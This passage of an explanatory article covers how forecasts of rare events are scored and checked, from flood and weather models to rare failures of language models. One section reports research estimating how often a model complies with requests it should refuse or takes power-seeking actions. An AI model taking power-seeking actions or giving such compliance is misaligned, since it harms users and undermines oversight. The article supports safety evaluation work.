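The town could therefore calculate the expected damage by asking enough yes-or-no questions. Some decisions also depend on a single threshold, such as whether the water will rise above the flood wall.

Thresholds are difficult to use because they must extend to very rare outcomes. If the town had the correct probability for every level of damage up to 1,000 on river B, those probabilities would account for only 9.4 of the expected damage of 22. The rest depends on floods with a chance of less than 0.13%, about which the town has almost no evidence. The nine measles thresholds failed for a related reason, as they all lay within the range of common outcomes. Merrill and colleagues recommend either thresholds far into the upper tail or a score that covers the whole distribution, such as the CRPS. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add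 quantile questions to ForecastBench this autumn.

Asking about many thresholds also helps only if the answers are consistent. Damage above 100 can't be more likely than damage above 20, for example, yet Lee and colleagues cite several reports that language models give inconsistent probabilities. Taleb's objection is therefore strong against a single yes-or-no question but weaker against a well-chosen set. It is still disputed whether any person or machine can estimate the most extreme probabilities well enough to use them.

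### Tests that give away the answer

Backtesting can make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model to predict, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no". Paleka and colleagues use this example to show that the choice of questions alone can reveal the outcomes.

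The same problem can badly distort a test of rare events. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions about whether unlikely events will happen within ten years, each with a 5% chance spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about five of the events will have happened. The other 995 or so questions will still be open, because those events have nine more years to occur. If the researcher collects only the settled questions, every answer will be "yes", and a forecaster who correctly said 5% will look far too sceptical. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had been settled early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a model that knew they had been settled by the test date.

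Writing questions from old news articles causes a similar bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what did not. One question in such a dataset was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

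Search engines can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic, still featured prominently. Even if every page has the right date, today's search engine may rank pages higher because later events made them important, which can make a rare event look more predictable than it was.

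A model may also copy human forecasts that it finds online. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared several leading systems with a simple baseline on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The baseline used the crowd's estimate where there was one and past frequencies elsewhere. The paper reports that only its own system was significantly better than this baseline.

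Luck can decide a ranking even without any leak. Many political and economic questions depend on the same election, so a system that treats one result as certain will do extremely well if it guesses right. If enough systems do this, the top-ranked one will probably be overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

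Leaked answers probably do not explain the reversal that Merrill and colleagues found. The Freeciv games were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The measles records are old enough to have been included, but memorising them would probably have helped the more capable models most and hidden the reversal.

Live questions such as those on ForecastBench prevent most leaks of the answer, but they must resolve soon enough to be useful, which excludes many slow or rare disasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-term forecasts among the open problems for AI forecasters, because waiting fifty years to score them is impractical.

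## How can forecasts of rare events be checked?

Developers can check forecasts of rare events by comparing the probabilities a system gave to extreme outcomes with how often those outcomes occurred, or by testing the system on known extremes that they kept out of its training data. These checks are better than an average score, which can hide serious errors, and better than scoring only the cases where a disaster occurred, which rewards false alarms. Some events are too rare to appear in any test of practical size, so researchers have to estimate their probability indirectly, as they now do for some failures of language models.

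### Errors that average scores hide

Suppose that the true chance of a flood is $q$ and a forecaster says $p$. The error raises the expected Brier score by $(p-q)^2$ and the expected logarithmic score by

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

| Forecast | True chance | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 51% | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

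Forecasting a 1% risk as 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score less than forecasting a fair coin toss as 51%. Under the logarithmic score, the understated risk worsens the expected score about 70 times as much as the coin-toss error.

If the chance of flooding is 1% each evening, there is a 37% chance that 100 evenings will pass without a flood. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time would score better than one who correctly said 1%, under both the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The town would need about 1,100 evenings with the logarithmic score, or about 2,000 with the Brier score, for the correct forecaster's expected lead to be twice the typical variation due to chance.

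### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often judges forecasts of rare events only by the disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

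Judging forecasts only on disasters that occurred makes a forecaster who always predicts disaster look best. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with a simulation. The outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a third of their variance is predictable. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part. A second forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and always issues it as the forecast. An "extremist" knows as much as the ideal forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

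| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, most of it usually comes from luck, so the ideal forecaster's central value averages only 0.67. The extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, as with earthquakes and recessions. If the predictable part is large enough, the ideal forecaster is also the best on extreme outcomes.

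The dilemma also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts of the current quarter, the best model had a CRPS of 0.292, against 0.330 for a simpler one. On the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model was slightly ahead, and its lead was larger for forecasts made three quarters earlier. When the researchers scored inflation forecasts only on quarters with high inflation, all four models appeared to predict the current quarter worse than a much later one, which makes little sense.

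Proper scoring rules explain what goes wrong. If the town applies the Brier score only to evenings that ended in a flood, the score is $(p-1)^2$, and the best forecast is 100% on every evening. Giving floods extra weight has a milder form of the same effect. When the true chance is 10% and a flood evening counts ten times as much as any other, the best forecast is 53%. In general, if $g(y)$ is the true density of the outcome and the town multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the best density to report is

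$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

This differs from the truth unless the weight is the same for every possible outcome, so the weighted score is no longer proper.

### Fair ways to focus on extremes

Grouping cases by the forecast avoids the dilemma. If a system gave a 30% chance of flooding on 50 evenings, about 15 floods should have followed. The extremist fails this check because the outcomes average 2.5 below the forecasts. The town should also check the evenings on which the system forecast little risk. If it gave a 0.1% chance on 10,000 evenings, about ten floods should have followed, and 100 would show that it understated the risk tenfold. Zhang and colleagues partly applied this approach when they compared weather models on cases where both had forecast a record.

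A town that wants a single score can use the threshold-weighted CRPS:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big[F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big]^2\,dz$$

The weight depends on the level $z$, not on the outcome $y$. To focus on high values, the town sets $w(z)$ to 1 above a threshold $r$ and 0 below it. The score then adds up the Brier scores for all levels above $r$, whether or not a flood occurred.

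Take the earlier example in which damage has a 10% chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0, with a threshold of 50.

| Forecast | Score on flood evenings | Score on other evenings | Average over all evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 40.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Certain flood | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| Certainly no flood | 50 | 0 | 5 |

A forecaster who always predicts a flood gets a perfect score on evenings when it floods but the worst average score. Forecasting the true probabilities gives the best average. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecaster likewise had the best threshold-weighted CRPS, at 0.018, and the extremist had the worst, at 0.575. But the forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution did almost as well as the ideal one, at 0.019.

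If the threshold is so high that no outcome in the test exceeds it, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast put above it, and the forecast that put the least there scores best. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests with 100 cases from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, the tests increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too light over a better one. They also found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at telling a good forecast from a bad one. A classical result in statistics implies that, when one of two forecasts is exactly right, a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score is close to the best possible. A weighted score is therefore most useful for showing where a forecast is good or bad, and it can't make up for a lack of extreme cases.

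### Why no score can pin down the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that changing the weights does not remove the difficulty. For properties of the far tail, such as the highest possible value or the shape parameter $\xi$ from extreme value theory, they show that no loss function always makes the true value the unique best forecast.

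If one flood in a million comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest come from a light-tailed one, the mixture is heavy-tailed, because nearly all the probability of sufficiently extreme floods comes from the heavy tail. But an expected score is an average, so the rare floods hardly affect it. If a loss function gives the answer "light" a better expected score than "heavy" for the pure light-tailed distribution, it must still do so when the share of heavy-tailed floods is small enough, even though the correct answer is now "heavy".

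Scoring a forecast of the whole distribution does not reliably show whether its tail is right. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast whose tail is too heavy can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. With the logarithmic score, mixing one part in a million of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one worsens the expected score by at most about 0.000001. If the heavy-tailed part has an infinite mean, the forecast implies infinite expected damage, yet no test of realistic length could detect the difference.

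Proper scores are still useful despite the theorem, because the truth has the best expected score under a strictly proper score, even if its lead can be tiny. Less remote features of the tail can also still be checked. Quantile loss can assess a forecast of the level that floods exceed once in 1,000 evenings. Suitable scores can assess that level together with the average damage on evenings beyond it. Banks call this average expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users usually want these quantities and need the tail's shape only as a step towards them. A town can also still estimate $\xi$ if it trusts the assumption that yearly maxima follow the formula from extreme value theory, because that assumption excludes the mixtures used in the proof.

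### Tail calibration

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove that the theorem still applies when several scoring rules are used at once. They propose directly checking whether a forecast's probabilities for extremes are reliable, by measuring how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ and by how much.

The occurrence ratio compares the number of outcomes above the threshold with the number the forecasts implied:

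$$\frac{\text{number of cases with } y_i > t}{\sum_i \big[1 - F_i(t)\big]}$$

If the forecast chances of the river exceeding 4 m add up to 20 evenings over several years, but it does so on 30, the ratio of observed to expected events is 1.5 and the forecasts understated the risk.

To check severity, the town calculates for each flood

$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)}$$

Suppose one evening's forecast gave a 2% chance of exceeding 4 m and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 4.6 m, and the river reached 4.6 m. Then $z$ is 0.75, because three-quarters of the probability above 4 m was for floods lower than this one. Over many floods, the values of $z$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, floods tend to be higher than the forecasts allowed for.

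The town needs both checks. A forecaster who halves the probability of every level above 4 m gets the severity of floods right but predicts half as many as occur. Another might predict the right number of floods but expect the severe ones on the wrong evenings.

Forecasts that pass a standard calibration check can still be badly calibrated in the tail. Allen and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin each day. On heads, he spreads half his probability evenly from −1 to 0 and half evenly from 0 to 1. On tails, he spreads half evenly from 0 to 1 and half evenly from 1 to 2. His errors cancel in the standard check, so he passes. But he puts the chance of an outcome above 0.9 at 5% on heads and 55% on tails, which averages 30%, when the true chance is 10%.

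Forecasts can also pass the tail test without being very useful. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day is calibrated in the tail but never warns that one day is more dangerous than another. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the test within groups of cases that share a relevant condition, such as similar weather, which would reveal this weakness. A proper score would also favour a forecaster who made good use of such information.

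The test's main limitation is again a lack of extreme cases. It is formally defined for thresholds that rise towards the highest possible outcome, but the town has to choose a threshold low enough that some outcomes exceed it. With only ten floods, the occurrence ratio has a typical error of about a third. Tail calibration can also guide training, as in the wind forecasts of Wessel and colleagues, but a check needs cases that were not used in training.

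### Keeping known disasters out of training

A model may do well on a past disaster because it learned from that disaster or one like it. AI weather models have failed on record-breaking heat and strong cyclones, which has raised the concern, as Chalumeau and colleagues put it, that these models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data. Researchers can test this by withholding selected extremes from the training data and checking whether the model can forecast them, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones.

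Nath and Palmer (2026), in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, call for more rigorous testing before public weather services widely adopt AI models. According to Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather*, they propose a standard protocol called AI Retraining Without Iconic Events (AIRWIE). Developers would train their models without an agreed set of famous extreme events, such as the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, and use those events only for testing. The University of Oxford's *More extreme weather is coming* (2026) adds that the set should represent the whole globe. It argues for standardised tests because the measured performance of AI weather models depends heavily on the hazard, the place and the definition of an extreme. An agreed set would also prevent developers from choosing the events on which their own model looks best.

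The result of such a test depends on how much data the researchers remove. If they exclude one heatwave but keep similar ones from other continents, the test measures whether the model can apply what it learned from other regions, as GraphCast apparently did for the rain in Dubai. To test whether it can extrapolate beyond its training data, they must remove comparable events worldwide. They also need a control, like the version Sun and colleagues trained without a random quarter of the data.

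A fixed rule for which events to exclude from training helps prevent researchers from choosing convenient test cases. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a test of StormGen, an AI model that generates possible rainstorms. The researchers drew a boundary around the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity and excluded all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 storms for each excluded one. It received the storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, but nothing about how long or intense the real storm became. Some of the generated storms reached the excluded region. This is evidence that the model can produce storms beyond its training range, but not that it would have predicted an extreme storm without the instruction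 to produce one.

Testing only on famous disasters also brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because a model that exaggerated every threat could do well. Testers can guard against this by including days that looked dangerous but ended mildly. Another problem is that the test applies to a model retrained without the disasters, while a weather service would presumably prefer to use one trained on all the data.

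### Failures too rare to sample

Language models raise a different problem. Developers can run as many tests as their budget allows, but users will send far more prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing none of these, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about 100.

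A test with no failures doesn't prove that the risk is low, just as a river record with no floods doesn't prove that a flood is unlikely. If a system failed on three prompts in a million, a test of one million prompts would have about a 5% chance of finding no failures, but ten billion prompts would produce about 30,000 failures.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of outputs that are too rare to find by random sampling. One method, importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then adjusts the estimate to compensate. If a tester makes a dangerous kind of prompt 1,000 times as common as in ordinary use, each resulting failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. For small language models, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both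 were more accurate than random sampling.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole passages of text. Their program cuts a passage at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours unusual text. It then reweights the results to recover the original probabilities. They used it to estimate how often a small model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read. The method covers one prompt or a few at a time, so it doesn't by itself give the failure rate across millions of prompts.

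### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt can be risky without causing a failure in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability $p$ that the model responds to each prompt with the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows.

Schwarzer and Niekum set out the method step by step. The tester converts each probability to a risk score, such as $s = -\log(-\log p)$, and ranks the prompts. Let $S(s)$ be the share of prompts that score above $s$. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share often falls in a nearly straight line:

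$$\log S(s) \approx as + b$$

The tester fits the line to the highest scores, for example the top ten, and extends it to estimate the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

$$s_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in rarity then raises the score threshold by 0.5.

| How rare the prompt is | Score | Chance of the unwanted behaviour |
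|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (extrapolated) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (extrapolated) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 0 | 37% |

The test might have produced no failures, but the line predicts that the riskiest of a million prompts would cause a failure more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts of behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. But the forecasts are reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If users send a rare kind that the test lacks, the forecast can be much too low, and no method that uses only common prompts can correct this.

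Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They estimated the probability that each response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the riskiest of another 2,050 prompts. Chance errors in fitting the line usually raise the forecast, but they don't reliably cancel this bias.

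Extrapolation has a safety advantage over importance sampling, which deliberately causes many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum note that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For a score $s$ that rises as the model gets closer to the rare output, and levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ that end at the output itself,

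$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the program discards the cases below the next level, copies the rest and alters the copies slightly while keeping them above that level. This way, it doesn't have to wait for the full event to occur by chance.

For the rarest words, methods that searched through text often found no suitable prompt and estimated the probability as zero. The program therefore alters the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally before choosing a word.

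Such estimates need a suitable score. If the true probability is one in ten million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-14}$, while scores based on relative error make it infinitely bad. Parulekar and Liu propose a proper score that stays finite. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, it is

$$B(q,p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and $\alpha$ sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible and $\alpha = 1.5$, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor receive equal penalties. At $\alpha = 2$, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is almost five times the penalty for one ten times too high. When averaging over many events, the researchers give more weight to rarer ones, so that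 the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity.

They tested the method on small models with one, two or four layers, for words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, staged sampling was more accurate than the strongest earlier method for the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might therefore choose a different method from one who wants to avoid false alarms.

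Staged sampling also relies on a fitted formula for how likely different activations are, and the method's estimates can be biased if the formula is wrong. The test covered only the chance that a model would output a particular next word, a much simpler event than a harmful answer from a commercial chatbot.

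## Which training methods help with rare and shifted cases, and at what price?

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 cases, 90 of them ordinary and 10 hard.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each ordinary case | 1 | 2 |
| Error on each hard case | 10 | 4 |
| Average error over all cases | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Average error over the worst tenth | 10 | 4 |

Plain training selects Model A because it has the lower average error. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) here means the average error over the worst tenth of cases. A developer who minimises CVaR selects Model B and accepts twice the error on ordinary cases.

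Several training methods make this trade. They can work well if the data contain enough rare cases and the developer has anticipated the shift. Otherwise, the developer usually needs more information, for example from simulations or the equations of a physics-based model.

### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest method is reweighting, in which the developer multiplies the loss on each case by a weight $w_i$ and minimises

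$$\hat{R}_w(f) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If ordinary cases have a weight of 1 and hard cases a weight of $w$, the total weighted error is $90 + 100w$ for Model A and $180 + 40w$ for Model B. Model B has the lower total when $w$ exceeds 1.5. Developers can also use weights to match the training data to a known shift, but here they choose $w$ based on how much they care about hard cases.

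Oversampling has a similar effect. The developer shows the model each rare case several times as often, but a model shown ten floods five times each still learns from only ten floods. If the developer copies the rare cases before splitting the data, the same flood can also end up in both the training and the test set. Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček (2026), in *EVEREST*, warn that aggressive oversampling of time series can leak information in this way or create artificial patterns, and they change the loss instead.

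Their model forecasts solar flares. Its main loss is focal loss, which gives more weight to the cases that the model currently gets wrong. If the model gives probability $p$ to a flare that then occurs, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the loss multiplies the logarithm by 0.81 for a flare forecast at 10% and by 0.01 for one forecast at 90%. Another term, based on extreme value theory, shapes the model's highest risk scores. In forecasts made one to three days ahead for flares of at least class C, the share of flares the model caught exceeded its false alarm rate by about 97 percentage points. The terms aimed at rare events don't account for all of this performance, because removing an extra term that used the ordinary logarithmic score cut the difference between the two rates by 65 points on the hardest task.

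Weights that depend on the outcome distort probabilities. As in the forecaster's dilemma, if each flood is counted ten times, the best-scoring forecast for a flood with a 10% chance is 53%. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, it is about 31%. With fixed weights, the developer can undo the distortion by dividing the forecast odds by the weight. Žilinskas and colleagues report an average gap of 1.6 percentage points between forecast and observed frequencies for strong flares three days ahead. That gap is small for a common event but could be large relative to the probability of a rare one.

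### Training on the worst cases

CVaR doesn't require the developer to say which cases are rare. For the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The best $t$ is a loss that separates the worst cases from the rest. For Model A with $\alpha = 0.1$, $t = 5$ works. Only the ten hard cases exceed it, each by 5, so the expectation is 0.5 and the formula gives $5 + 0.5/0.1 = 10$. During training, the developer computes the loss on every case in a batch, keeps the worst tenth and adjusts the model to reduce their average loss. The selected cases change as the model improves. In our example, Model B does better on this measure whenever the share of worst cases is set below 70%, so preferring it doesn't depend on an extreme setting.

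A large loss can come from a wrong label or bad luck, neither of which gives the model anything useful to learn. If 5% of the training labels are wrong and the model correctly disagrees with them, those cases could fill half of the worst tenth. Or suppose a flood follows 10% of evenings with certain weather, and nothing in the data shows which ones. Under the logarithmic score, the flood evenings are the worst tenth of cases whenever the forecast is below 50%. Training on CVaR therefore raises the forecast from a correct 10% to 50%, where the loss is the same with or without a flood.

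### Preparing for a set of possible futures

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{U}$ that the developer chooses:

$$\min_f \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

CVaR is a special case. Its set contains every reweighting of the past data that makes no case more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before. For the worst tenth, $\alpha = 0.1$, so a case can become at most ten times as common.

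Suppose the developer expects only the share of hard cases to change. If that share is $r$, the average error is $1 + 9r$ for Model A and $2 + 2r$ for Model B. A third model, Model C, has an error of 3.9 on every case. The table gives each model's error under the worst distribution in each of three sets.

| Largest share of hard cases in the set | Model A | Model B | Model C | DRO selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
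| 12% | 2.08 | 2.24 | 3.9 | A |
| 30% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | B |
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 3.9 | C |

The smallest set gives no protection if hard cases later make up 30% of the total. The largest leads the developer to choose Model C, which beats Model B only if hard cases exceed 95%. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) argue more generally in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* that a small set may miss the conditions in which people use the model, and a large one can make the model too cautious.

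A set made only of reweighted past cases also leaves out anything that has never happened, such as the effect of paving the fields upstream. The developer could add invented distributions to the set, but would have to guess the effects of the change.

In the version over named groups, often called group DRO, the developer divides the data into groups $g$ and minimises the loss on the worst one:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid \text{group } g\big]$$

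The groups might be rain days and snowmelt days, or online comments that mention different religions. Training alternates between two steps. The program first multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Because the method averages over whole groups, a few wrong labels matter less than they do under CVaR. But the developer has to know in advance which groups matter and record which group each training case belongs to. If a group has a high loss because its outcomes are unpredictable, training will also keep prioritising it over groups whose predictions could improve.

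### When the weights stop mattering

Reweighting can lose its effect in a large network that fits every training case. If the loss on each case is zero, the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are. The average loss over the worst tenth of cases and the loss on the worst group are also zero, so CVaR and group DRO cannot reduce them further.

Under the logarithmic score, the loss never quite reaches zero, but the weights still fade. Let $m$ be the logarithm of the odds that a classifier gives to the correct answer. Once $m$ is fairly large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Giving the case a weight of 100 changes this to

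$$100\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-4.6)}$$

The weighted case therefore has the same loss as an unweighted case whose $m$ is 4.6 lower. That is a big difference when $m$ is 3, but if long training raises $m$ to several hundred, it hardly matters, and the model draws nearly the same boundary between the classes as it would have without weights.

Developers can preserve the effect of weighting examples by stopping training early or penalising large parameters, so that the network doesn't fit every case. But this can make the model worse on rare kinds of case, because Feldman's theorem implies that a model sometimes has to memorise single examples to do well on them. Example weights also keep their effect when a model can't fit all its training data. In del Águila Ferrandis's simulated ship, for example, losses that put more weight on large rolls changed the forecasts.

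### How much accuracy does protection cost?

As described earlier, Wessel and colleagues often paid for better calibration on extreme winds with somewhat worse calibration overall. They trained their models on

$$\bar{S} + \gamma\,T$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average of an ordinary proper score and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the extra term $T$. In one version, $T$ was a weighted score that concentrated on strong winds. In another, it directly penalised poor calibration in the tail.

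A model that can't represent the true distribution faces this trade-off, though other models may avoid it. For example, the earlier bell curve put the chance of damage of 100 or more at 0.13%, when the true figure was 10%. Increasing its standard deviation from 30 to 70 corrects this, but it also raises the forecast chance of damage above 50 from 9%, which was nearly right, to 28%.

Cetinkaya and colleagues measured the performance lost by protecting against shift. They took eight existing language models and trained only the weights used to combine their answers. The first task was to sort questions into six types, such as questions about people or places. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the test questions with the type that was hardest for the models, until no other type remained. They repeated this with film reviews, which the models rated from very negative to very positive.

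They also tested two natural shifts: online comments that mention different demographic groups, and news headlines from later years than the training data. The table's last column gives the results of their own method, robust satisficing.

| Test | Plain training | DRO | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no shift | 78.5% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Questions, 32% replaced | 74.9% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
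| Questions, all of the hardest type | 67.1% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| Film reviews, no shift | 52.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Film reviews, all of the hardest type | 28.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| Online comments, overall | 70.1% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Online comments, worst group | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Headlines from later years | 78.1% | 76.3% | 78.8% |

On the questions, DRO scored one percentage point lower than plain training when there was no shift and 2.8 points higher at full shift. On the film reviews, it scored 2.9 points lower without shift and 4.2 points higher at full shift. On the online comments, it slightly improved accuracy both overall and for the worst group. On the later headlines, it did worse than plain training, even in the worst year, probably because news topics and writing styles changed in ways that DRO had not prepared the model for.

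Robust satisficing avoids choosing the size of the set. The developer instead chooses an acceptable expected loss $\tau$ for familiar conditions, and the method looks for the smallest $\kappa$ such that

$$\text{expected loss under } Q \;\le\; \tau + \kappa \times \text{distance of } Q \text{ from the familiar data}$$

for every mix of classes $Q$. A small $\kappa$ means that performance declines slowly as conditions change. On the film reviews, this cost 4.9 points without shift, more than DRO did, but gained 8 points at full shift.

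The comparison probably favours the new method, because its designers chose its setting separately for each dataset but kept the published settings for DRO and the other competing methods. One of the eight language models also behaved much like Model B. On its own, it scored 70.6% on the questions without shift and 70.0% at full shift, where it matched DRO's combination of all eight. A developer who expected severe shift could therefore have done as well as DRO by choosing that model.

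### A correction that made extremes harder to detect

Giving extremes more weight in training doesn't guarantee better forecasts of them. *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026) describes a global dataset that labels heatwaves, cold waves, heavy rain, strong winds and drought over land from 1981 to 2022. Each label includes a score for how unusual the weather was for that place. The researchers used these scores to train a small network to correct the finished forecasts of FourCastNet, the AI weather model from the cyclone experiment, with errors counting for more in places and on days with more extreme weather.

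The correction cut the typical error in seven-day wind speed forecasts by 30% to 55%. But it made detection of extremes worse for every hazard tested, in both test years and at every lead time. Detection was measured with a score designed for rare yes-or-no events, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The largest drop was 0.45, for extreme wind one day ahead.

Liu and colleagues did not establish why. Blurring could be part of the reason, because a correction that still rewards small errors at each point can weaken the peaks that a detector needs. But under the formula for squared error in the section on blurred storms, weakening a forecast that has realistic variation lowers its typical error by at most 29%, even when the forecast is useless. The correction must also have fixed other errors, such as a consistent bias.

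The researchers also tested six other forecasting systems one day ahead, and these tended to predict too few temperature extremes but too many wind extremes. A correction that made every forecast more extreme would therefore help with the temperature error but worsen the wind error.

The experiment was deliberately small, and the correction could change only FourCastNet's final forecast, not how the model computes it. Subich and colleagues had more success retraining GraphCast itself with a loss that no longer rewarded blurring. The failure is therefore evidence against adding a simple correction at the end, but not against changing the loss in general.

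### Simulating extremes that the records lack

A developer can also add training examples without changing the loss. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) argues that global AI weather models need a loss that covers the whole atmosphere because they have to predict its large-scale movements. It therefore proposes separate regional models for extremes, trained on detailed physics-based simulations of storms.

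Sun and colleagues also conclude from their cyclone experiment that adding data helps AI models forecast beyond the historical record. Their evidence that simulated data would help is indirect, because the strong cyclones that helped FourCastNet came from ERA5, not from a purpose-made simulation.

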